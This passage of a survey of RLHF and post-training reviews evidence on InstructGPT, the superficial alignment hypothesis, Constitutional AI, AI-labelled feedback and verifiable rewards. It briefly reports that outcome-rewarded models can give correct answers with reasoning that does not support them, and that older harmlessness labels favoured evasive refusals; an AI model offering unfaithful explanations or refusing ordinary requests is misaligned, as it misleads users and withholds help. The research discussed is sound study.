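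The tests for bias used pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as a pronoun, for example a mechanic saying that "he" or "she" had finished a repair. A model that gives both sentences the same probability scores 1, and the score falls as the two probabilities move apart. On the two sets of pairs, InstructGPT scored 0.737 and 0.413, and GPT-3 scored 0.735 and 0.410. When the prompt asked for respectful and unbiased text, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on both. The measure is crude because it counts any strong preference as bias, whether or not it fits a stereotype, but the results don't support the idea that feedback reduced bias.

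### Losses on public datasets

The results below are for the largest models. They show how much reinforcement learning lowered scores on standard tests, which researchers call an alignment tax, and how much of the loss OpenAI recovered by mixing in pretraining text. Higher scores are better, and "examples" means that the prompt included a few solved questions.

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | After demonstrations | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
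|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | Examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | No examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reasoning over a passage) | Examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | No examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | Examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English translation | No examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
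| HellaSwag (common sense) | Examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | No examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT recovered nearly all of the lost performance, and on HellaSwag it surpassed GPT-3. The exception was DROP without examples, where InstructGPT scored little more than half of what GPT-3 did. Most of that loss had already occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Answer style may explain some of it. The test measures word overlap with the expected answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences scores lower even when it is right. Examples in the prompt show the model the expected format, which could explain why the gap nearly disappears when they are included.

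The repair roughly doubled the time that reinforcement learning took. It made little difference to the raters' preferences, so people comparing answers to customers' prompts would hardly have noticed the losses or the repair. The KL penalty had failed to prevent these losses, but it did affect the raters' scores, which were poor for models trained with no penalty and for models trained with a hundred times the usual one.

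### How far the win rates can be trusted

The raters in these tests had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what each customer wanted from the prompt alone. The researchers acknowledge that the raters may sometimes have guessed wrong. The prompts also favoured InstructGPT. Customers had written them for an earlier version of the model, so most were plain instructions, which GPT-3 handles badly.

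Ouyang and colleagues checked the second problem by repeating the comparison with prompts that customers had written to suit GPT-3 and had sent to it. The results did not change significantly, although InstructGPT did slightly worse at the larger model sizes. This is probably the most convincing check in the paper, because these prompts should have given GPT-3 an advantage.

Another possibility is that InstructGPT had learned the tastes of its 40 or so raters. To test this, the researchers hired a separate group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did. The researchers also split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups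 and 69.6% of those made by raters in the fifth group. Chance would give 50%, and raters agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

These checks rule out overfitting to individual raters. They are weaker evidence about the public's preferences, since the new raters were also contractors from the same two companies. Raters prioritized helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They therefore preferred InstructGPT by a somewhat different standard from the one used to train it, which makes the result a little stronger.

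### A second laboratory's results

Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, published a similar study a month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. They were judging replies to their own requests, so they knew what the requests meant. However, they were paid to invent tasks and didn't necessarily need the answers.

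Anthropic trained its models without demonstrations. It started with a model trained to behave as if a fixed prompt always came before the conversation, a method that Bai and colleagues compare to simple prompting. Crowdworkers preferred the models that had then gone through reinforcement learning. So training on human comparisons can improve a model without a demonstration stage, if another method has first made it act like an assistant.

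The researchers also retrained the models about once a week on fresh comparisons of their latest answers, and crowdworkers rated the retrained models significantly better. The improvement also appeared in a controlled experiment that held the amount of data fixed, so it didn't come simply from having more comparisons. In another test, crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about that figure because the test was not adversarial and may not represent real tasks.

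The two laboratories' results on standard tests differ. Anthropic's small models got worse after RLHF, but its models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better when the prompt contained no examples and equally well when it did. Anthropic did this without adding pretraining text to the feedback training, whereas OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model got worse without it. The choice of tests may explain much of the difference. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, and the one on which its large models did not improve, TriviaQA, requires a written answer. OpenAI's model also lost the most on tests with written answers, and it lost only a few points on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test that both laboratories used. If so, feedback training interfered with how the models express answers more than it affected their knowledge.

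### Open models that report each stage

Outside researchers can rarely repeat these comparisons because they need a copy of the model from each stage of training. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) names OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, as a notable exception. The institute has published versions from before post-training and after each post-training stage.

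A newer example is *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a technical report on open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. After pretraining, the developers applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO on preferences, and a final stage that trained the models to follow a written charter. They tested the models after each stage, and the overall average score rose every time, climbing in total from 47.3% to 55.0% for the smaller model and from 52.2% to 61.2% for the larger. On held-out tests, which are a better guide to what the training added in general, the gains were less than half as large, from 48.2% to 51.7% and from 53.2% to 56.4%.

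These are benchmark scores, so they don't show whether people preferred the later versions. The developers also found that, on three chat benchmarks, reinforcement learning shortened the larger model's average response from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then lengthened it to 495. A rater comparing the versions before and after DPO would typically see one answer nearly twice as long as the other. The summarisation researchers had to correct for the same complication in 2020.

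*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, has eight stages. RLHF comes last, after supervised fine-tuning and six rounds of reinforcement learning on skills such as reasoning, coding and searching. Its developers use RLHF to improve open-ended answers, for which no strict automatic check exists. They report each stage's effect on the benchmarks it was meant to improve, so the stages are hard to compare. For supervised fine-tuning, they used nine million samples, all from public datasets, and commissioned no new human annotation.

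OpenAI's post introducing ChatGPT gave no win rates for the separate stages of its training. The closest measurements are the InstructGPT results, but demonstrations and rankings may have contributed in quite different proportions with ChatGPT's base model and training data.

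## Tests of whether feedback teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones

OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, but it inferred this from the small scale of the training rather than testing it directly. Researchers have since looked for ways to test this, mostly by trying to get a base model to behave like an assistant with as little help as possible.

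Much of this work concerns the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and alignment (here, the training that turns it into an assistant) teaches it which formats to use with people. OpenAI had made a weaker claim, that its own procedure had a limited ability to teach. If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

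### A thousand demonstrations

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons, a reward model or reinforcement learning. They took 750 from websites where people answer questions, publish how-to guides or post stories, wrote 200 themselves and picked 50 from an existing dataset of language tasks. The prompts varied, but the answers all had roughly the style of a helpful assistant.

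Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with several others on 300 prompts, and could say that neither answer was significantly better.

| Opponent | LIMA preferred or tied | Opponent preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% | 57% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% | 42% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% | 35% |

The answers date from April 2023, and the first column includes ties, so the figures aren't comparable with InstructGPT's win rates. LIMA's result against DaVinci003 is still striking, because OpenAI trained DaVinci003 with far more human feedback. But the two models had different base models, and LIMA may have won because LLaMA was better pretrained. Testing this would require a comparison with LLaMA 65B trained with RLHF, which is missing.

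LIMA also needed more human input than "1,000 examples" suggests. Its answers were long, about 685,000 tokens in total, slightly more than all of InstructGPT's demonstrations. The researchers took 400 of them from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, choosing the top answers to popular questions and requiring each answer to have a score of at least 10 from users. Together, those answers had at least 4,000 net upvotes, so people's preferences shaped the data even though nobody trained a reward model on the votes.

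A smaller experiment in the same paper is better evidence for the hypothesis. None of the 1,000 demonstrations was a conversation, and LIMA failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges in 6 out of 10 live chats. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 example conversations and trained the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. LLaMA had probably learned how dialogue works from its pretraining corpus, and the examples made it apply what it had learned, since 30 conversations seem too few to teach this from scratch.

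Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

### Prompting instead of training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues examined what assistant training changes, token by token, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They had a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's choice. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2%. Many of the other tokens concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer.

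This is good evidence that the base model could supply most of the content, but the method overstates its ability. The base model always continued an answer that the chat model had begun, so it could be counted as agreeing with the chat model even where, on its own, it would have replied to the question with more questions. The percentages also understate the importance of the remaining differences. In an answer of 200 tokens, 7.8% is about 16 tokens, and a single token can determine whether the model answers or refuses, or whether a sum is correct.

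Lin and colleagues then tested a base model without any further training. They put the same 671-word prompt, called URIAL, before every request. It contained general instructions for an assistant and three sample questions with answers. OpenAI's models scored the answers to the requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety.

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Trained assistant |
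|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (with RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (demonstrations only) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (with RLHF) |

With the prompt alone, two of the three base models outperformed their trained versions. The prompted models sometimes avoided mistakes that training had introduced. For example, Mistral's trained version denied that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the base model with the prompt gave the new name correctly. But the researchers found weaknesses in mathematics and coding, and said these tasks may still require training.

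URIAL also depended partly on human feedback, because Lin and colleagues modelled their sample answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which users found more appealing. The experiment shows that a base model can produce that style when given examples of it, but not that anyone would have found the style without asking people what they liked.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) reported less favourable results for URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 marks out of 10. For Llama 2 70B, the base model scored 7.11 with the URIAL prompt, and the trained version scored 7.20. The gap was much wider for stronger models: 6.40 against 8.74 for Llama 3 70B, and 6.50 against 8.99 for GPT-4, whose base version OpenAI had made available to the researchers.

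Most of GPT-4's deficit came from follow-up questions. The prompted base model scored 7.96 on first answers and 5.04 on second ones, while the trained model scored about 9 on both. URIAL's examples were all single exchanges, which partly explains the low follow-up score. Using two-turn examples raised the follow-up score of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for its trained version. Simply adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

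Prompting therefore reproduces much of what assistant training does, though less as models improve. The remaining gap doesn't prove that training taught the stronger models anything new, since a better prompt might close it. It also doesn't show the effect of RLHF alone, because the companies had trained these assistants with a mixture of methods.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after post-training. On multiple-choice questions from academic and professional exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining.

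The conclusion is well supported for multiple-choice questions. Format and style matter little in the answers, so these questions test knowledge fairly directly, but for the same reason they would miss an improvement in organising an essay or following a complicated instruction. Feedback training may even have lowered scores on medical tests. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that the base model scored 3–5% higher than the released one.

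By contrast, GPT-4's large improvement on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions, came after RLHF. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. RLHF may have brought out facts that the base model already represented. A base model predicts what people write, and people often write that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. It could complete that sentence with the familiar saying even if it also represented the truth. OpenAI noted that it had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions appeared in the post-training data.

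### Abilities that improve with more examples

The tests described so far mostly used chat questions, which a model may need very little further training to answer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) chose tasks with checkable answers, including school mathematics, coding and questions that require combining several facts. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasingly large sets of up to 10,000 examples.

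If training only had to show the model a format, accuracy should have levelled off early. Instead it followed a power law,

accuracy ∝ (number of examples)^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, for example, sixteen times as many examples would double the accuracy. The trend can't continue for ever, because accuracy stops at 100%, but it held over the range they tested.

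The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had nearly levelled off after 100 examples, as expected under the hypothesis, but errors of reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as they added more examples.

One study compared a copy of Llama 3 8B trained on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations with another trained on 1,000 examples of the task itself.

| Task | Accuracy, LIMA examples | Accuracy, task examples | Judge preferred LIMA copy | Judge preferred task copy |
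|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Combining facts | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

On mathematics, the judge (again GPT-4o) overwhelmingly preferred the copy that was usually wrong. This weakens LIMA's original win rates as evidence for the hypothesis, because a model can acquire an assistant's manner without becoming good at the task. Human judges who checked the calculations might have chosen differently, though.

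Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. Their results refute the idea that a handful of examples is always enough, but they are weaker evidence that training created the ability. A model might already be able to do each step of a calculation and still need thousands of examples to do all the steps reliably. The researchers allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning or learn to apply it effectively.

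One of their own experiments shows that even a fourfold rise in accuracy can be elicitation. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the base model's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. A version fine-tuned to combine facts, on data containing nothing about these events, answered 32% correctly. The extra correct answers must have come from what the base model already contained or could guess.

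All of this concerns supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which contain far more information than rankings do. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can either add reasoning ability or sharpen existing ability, depending on how developers arrange the training stages.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the superficial part of alignment separately. The researchers extracted from trained models only the shallow changes to the final choice of token, which can restyle an answer but can't alter how the model relates one part of a text to another. They added these changes to models without the rest of the training and compared the results with fully trained models. The shallow changes accounted for a significant part of the effect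 of training, especially on safety and toxicity, while tasks that required reasoning or understanding context depended on deeper changes. The researchers could also transfer the shallow changes from a smaller model to a larger one, which suggests that much of what makes a model polite or cautious has little to do with its particular knowledge.

### Measuring how much information a model needs

Some of this disagreement comes from vague terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Supporters of the hypothesis could therefore emphasise how few examples a model needs to do well, while critics could point to how many it needs to reach its best score.

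They propose a common measure, the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use the model θ

The first quantity minus the second is the information that the model contains about the task. A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably be very long. With a language model available, the program might contain only a prompt, or a few examples and an instruction to fine-tune on them. In these terms, the hypothesis is that the first quantity is large and the second is small for many tasks of practical interest.

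Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built programs by several methods and used their lengths as upper limits. They tested three open models on mathematics, translation and following instructions. On some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But reaching the best performance with a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, the same performance took a program several orders of magnitude shorter.

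This accounts for both sets of earlier results. LIMA and URIAL showed that a short program can bring out much of what a base model can do, and Raghavendra and colleagues showed that it can't bring out everything. InstructGPT's rankings could carry at most about 94 kilobytes, not much less than the 151 kilobytes that worked here, though the models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only rough.

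The measure has two limits as a test of whether feedback teaches new abilities. It doesn't count the work of finding a short program, which may take a lot of data and trial and error. It also counts a program's length but not its running time. If a small amount of feedback started a long period of practice, as the rules of Go do in self-play, the model could gain a lot of skill and the measure would still show very little added information.

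### What changes inside the model

Another approach is to compare a model's internal activity before and after training. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) does this for party politics in Llama 3.1 8B. Tam had previously used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the trained model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones. The new study compared the activations of the base and trained models on 84 prompts.

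The base model's continuations were often one-sided. It continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster for the American people, and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The trained model produced balanced summaries. Its scores along the partisan direction covered less than a quarter of the base model's range.

Tam then split the activations into smaller components and strengthened some of them. When Tam strengthened one associated with attacks on President Biden, the base model produced text dismissing federal diversity programmes as a joke, but the trained model's descriptions of them stayed neutral. Tam concludes that RLHF left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the output.

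Some connection remains, so "cut" is too strong. Tam's earlier work found that pushing the trained model along the whole partisan direction could intensify partisan content and even reverse its stance. Tam also defined the direction using the trained model, and cautions that the base model's scores along it may not measure partisanship. The trained model had learned both to follow instructions and to satisfy raters, so the comparison doesn't show that RLHF alone caused the change.

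The study covers only one model and one topic, but that is enough to show that a model can give consistently neutral answers while still containing what it needs to give partisan ones. A model's behaviour alone therefore doesn't show what training removed. Tam notes that the result may not generalise to other models or methods. The study also doesn't directly test whether feedback teaches new abilities, because it examines training that holds something back. A model could well keep its partisan associations and also learn to write better code.

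In broader comparisons of base and post-trained models, facts stay stored in the same places, and the internal direction that separates true statements from false ones hardly changes. But the direction associated with refusing a request does change, and some new representations of knowledge appear. Post-training plausibly builds much of a model's refusal behavior, because a base model has little occasion to turn down a request.

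### Losses of calibration and variety

Post-training changed GPT-4's confidence as well as its manner. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns a probability of 70%. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes this as a general effect of instruction tuning and RLHF, even where accuracy improves, but it cites OpenAI's work for the claim and so adds little independent evidence.

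This may happen because a model does best in pretraining by giving each continuation its true probability, whereas RLHF moves probability towards whatever scores higher. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the reward model scores the first higher by 0.1. At InstructGPT's setting for the KL penalty, the model that best balances reward against the penalty would give the first answer 99.6% of the time. Its probabilities would no longer reflect its uncertainty, even though it had learned nothing new about the question.

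The same arithmetic reduces variety. If a model is equally likely to begin a story in any of ten ways, and raters like one of them very slightly more (again by 0.1), the ideal model would use that opening about 94% of the time. Raters ranked each answer on its own merits, so the reward model could not learn that ten different stories are worth more than the same story repeated ten times.

Real training stops well short of this ideal, but there are signs that it narrows the variety of a model's answers. Zhao and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At high temperatures, the base model picked more unlikely tokens and its answers got much worse, while the trained model's answers stayed about equally good. In Tam's study, the 84 prompts activated 706 different internal components in the base model and only 244 in the trained one. Neither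 result measures variety directly, as comparing many answers to the same prompt would.

How much the loss of variety matters depends on the request. Someone who wants a fact or a working program doesn't need variety, and a model that picks fewer unlikely tokens makes fewer mistakes. But more than half of the requests from InstructGPT's customers were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A narrower model is worse for a person who wants twenty ideas, or for thousands of people who ask for a story and get much the same one, even if raters would prefer each of its answers in a comparison.

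### Why reliable access matters

Calling the training "superficial" is a claim about where abilities come from, and it doesn't settle how useful they are to users. GPT-3 could explain a piece of code about half the time it was asked. A person who needs the explanation usually can't tell whether it is right, so the ability is of limited use until it is dependable.

The benefit grows with the length of the task. Suppose a job has ten steps, errors are independent, and nobody corrects them. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the job about once in a thousand attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The model could already do every step, so in one sense it has learned nothing, but it is now fairly useful for a job it almost always failed before.

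The shorter programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found after post-training support a similar conclusion. Someone has to supply any information that a model needs to do a task well but doesn't contain in an accessible form. With a base model, the user or a developer supplies it, while post-training supplies much of it once for everybody. A company could get part of this benefit by attaching a hidden prompt like URIAL to each request, so convenience alone is a weak argument for training. The stronger argument is that trained models held up better over several turns and across sampling settings.

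In *Beyond "Just Style"*, Lambert objects to describing RLHF as mere style transfer because the way a text presents information affects what a reader gets from it. He compares answers from two versions of the same open model, one trained on demonstrations and the other also on preferences. The answers contain similar information, but the second is longer and more structured. A reader looking for one point may find it faster in the second answer, or may have to read more to find it. Lambert accepts that developers have often taken such changes in style too far, and he quotes a 2023 report on Alibaba's Qwen models in which preference training improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

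## Experiments that replace human raters with machines

During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, a reward model scored every answer, but it had learned to score them from people's comparisons of answers. Researchers have since had machines make the comparisons too, or replaced comparisons with automatic checks. If the resulting models are just as good, the benefit of feedback training doesn't depend on people judging the answers, although people may still have to decide what counts as a good answer.

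### Constitutional AI

Anthropic wanted an assistant that would turn down harmful requests and explain why. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained one without any human labels for harmfulness. In place of those labels they wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. They started with a model that had already learned to be helpful through RLHF on human comparisons, then proceeded as follows:

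1. They gave this model about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these and a model had written the rest. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app.
2. They asked the model to criticise its own answer, using a principle picked at random. It replied that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
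3. They asked it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism, and repeated the cycle to get four revisions per prompt.
4. They fine-tuned a base model on the revisions, along with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.
5. The fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to each harmful prompt. Another model then received a multiple-choice question asking which answer better fitted a principle. The probabilities it gave the two options became the label, so an answer could win by 80% to 20% instead of outright.
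6. They trained a reward model on these 182,831 machine comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

The models' critiques of their own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when the researchers skipped the critique and asked only for a revision.

Crowdworkers judged the final models and found the new assistant more harmless than one trained entirely on human comparisons. It was also almost never evasive. But Anthropic had changed its instructions to crowdworkers since collecting the human comparisons. It had originally asked only for the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded replies like "I can't answer that". In the final tests, it asked crowdworkers to prefer answers that engaged with the request and explained the objection. The older labels therefore reflected a standard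 that Anthropic had since abandoned, while the researchers could write their principles with the new one in mind. So the experiment is weak evidence that a model judges harm better than people do, and better evidence that a developer can change its standards more cheaply by rewriting a few sentences than by collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

### Human and AI labels for the same answers

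A fairer test would have people and a model label the same pairs of answers. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) did this at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using existing datasets of human comparisons. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. For each case, three people ranked the results without knowing the source of the feedback.

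| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to supervised model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to supervised model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

None of these differences between human and AI feedback was statistically significant. Correcting for length lowered both win rates on summaries by 12 points, to 59% for AI feedback and 61% for human feedback, so the two remained about equal. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, raters judged 88% of answers harmless from the model trained with AI feedback, 76% from the model trained with human feedback and 64% from the supervised model.

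The labelling model agreed with the human choice on 78% of the summary pairs, about as often as raters agree with each other (73–77%). That figure is probably too high, because the researchers only tested the model on pairs where the rater had been confident. The reward models trained on its labels also predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels, at 74% against 79% for summaries and 68% against 76% for helpful dialogue. Surprisingly, the final models did equally well, so reinforcement learning evidently didn't need all the accuracy that the human labels supplied.

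Training on machine feedback could work even with a weak labelling model. When Lee and colleagues used a labelling model as small as the one they were training, it agreed with people only 63% of the time. More than half the time, it picked the answer in the same position even after they swapped the order. They averaged its judgements over both orders to reduce this bias, and people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time.

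In another experiment, a copy of the starting model scored answers to requests for help on a scale of 1 to 10, and these scores served directly as the reward. The trained model beat the starting model 66% of the time, which fits the earlier suggestion that judging answers is easier than writing them for networks too.

Random labelling errors largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a consistent bias doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the effect of such bias on later training as a central question about AI feedback. Lee and colleagues recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law, where an inherited bias could do serious harm.

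The labelling model had itself learned from text that people wrote, and the researchers had written its instructions. So the experiment shows only that a developer may not need a person to judge each new pair of answers, at least for summaries and everyday requests. It didn't test what a model could learn to prefer without human examples.

### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones, but they gave each method the same number of comparisons. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, instead gave each method the same budget. They estimated that a human comparison costs $1.30 and that a machine-made one costs one or two cents, including writing the conversation. For helpfulness, $100 therefore buys 76 human comparisons or about 9,800 machine-made ones.

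Researchers trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. Most of the benefit from machine-made data came from the first few hundred dollars spent, and spending more didn't help or even did harm. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 88% to 79% when the researchers raised the budget to $1,000. The best human data, from the HelpSteer3 collection, had barely any effect at those budgets. At $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, it overtook the best machine-made result for two of the three models, but in summarisation human data never matched the machine-made data.

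The result for helpfulness depends on the price of human work. Banerjee and colleagues tested prices from $1.00 to $1.60 per comparison, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a set of reward models, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, 10,000 comparisons would cost between $1,000 and $7,000. If comparisons as good as HelpSteer3's were available for ten cents each, human data would already be competitive at a total cost of $1,000. They may not be available at that price, because the higher estimate came from a project in which workers also had to hold the conversations.

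The final judge was another language model. On 50 helpfulness cases, it agreed with two of the researchers 72% and 76% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time. This agreement is reasonable, but 50 cases is a small sample, and a model judge may be biased towards the style of model-written data. The human and machine-made datasets also contained different answers. The human summarisation data dates from 2020, so the newer machine-made data may have led to better results partly because its summaries were better examples to imitate, regardless of who ranked them.

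Human labels don't guarantee quality either. One of the human datasets consisted of preferences inferred from the scores of Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Reddit users vote for jokes as well as useful answers, and they often see some comments much earlier than others.

Combining human and machine labels didn't help. Lee and colleagues found no gain over human labels alone, and nearly all the mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues tried did worse than the better of the two sources. But these experiments simply pooled the labels. People may be more useful if they work on the cases that machines get wrong.

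The Skywork developers had fewer than 20 annotators check a small part of the data and used automatic methods to curate tens of millions of further pairs. They say that human effort covered only a couple of per cent of the final data but produced most of the gains, yet they also report that the largest gains came in the automatic stage. Both could be true if the human-checked pairs guided that stage, but this makes the human contribution hard to measure. Adding 12 million pairs without any curation brought almost no improvement. *ACT as Human* (2025), a study of dataset labelling rather than chat models, had people correct labels that a model had flagged as doubtful. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of human work. Because the model overlooked some mistakes, people had to check somewhat more items than the number of wrong labels. Checking an extra 10% nearly eliminated the resulting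 loss of accuracy in four of six datasets.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

A developer also has to decide what kind of data to buy. The early OpenAI studies couldn't settle this, because none of them compared rankings with an equal investment in demonstrations. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) come closer to that comparison in *Balancing the Budget*. In more than 1,000 training runs, they split totals of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons in different proportions. They trained small open models on summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics.

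With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more, the best mixture was mostly comparisons, often about three for every demonstration. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples in that proportion did as well as 20,000 of which three-quarters were demonstrations. So comparisons add something that more demonstrations would not, at least if both cost the same.

Training on comparisons alone worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with just a word or phrase and showed no working, and 10,000 comparisons failed to teach it the required step-by-step format. When the researchers spent a tenth of the budget on demonstrations first, scores on mathematics and similar tasks improved by 15–20%. This supports Lowe's remark that ranking isn't much use while all of a model's answers are poor.

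For each task, both kinds of data came from people or both came from models, so the study doesn't compare human feedback with AI feedback. Its advice applies to developers who buy either.

### Rewards from an automatic check

Some tasks need no judge, because a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or run a model's code against a set of tests. The model gets a reward of 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't, and reinforcement learning makes successful kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. People or models still have to supply the problems and the checks, but after that the program can score any number of attempts without a rater or a reward model.

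In a common version of this training, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0, two successes in eight attempts give an average of 0.25. The two successes score 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the six failures score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

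The method suits mathematics and code because checking an answer is much easier than producing one. It is a poor fit for advice and writing, because there is no answer key for whether someone should leave a job, and two good stories may have nothing in common. *SARL* (2026) describes this dependence on objective answers as a bottleneck for the whole approach.

Even in mathematics, checking the final answer doesn't check the explanation. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning, and whether another model could work out the answer from that reasoning. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure either. A student who wants to learn the method could therefore get the right answer with an explanation that doesn't support it.

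### Whether automatic rewards create abilities

Verifiable rewards have revived the question behind the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is whether training after pretraining teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the methods in use at the time did not teach models anything new.

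The researchers measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of which problems it can solve at all.

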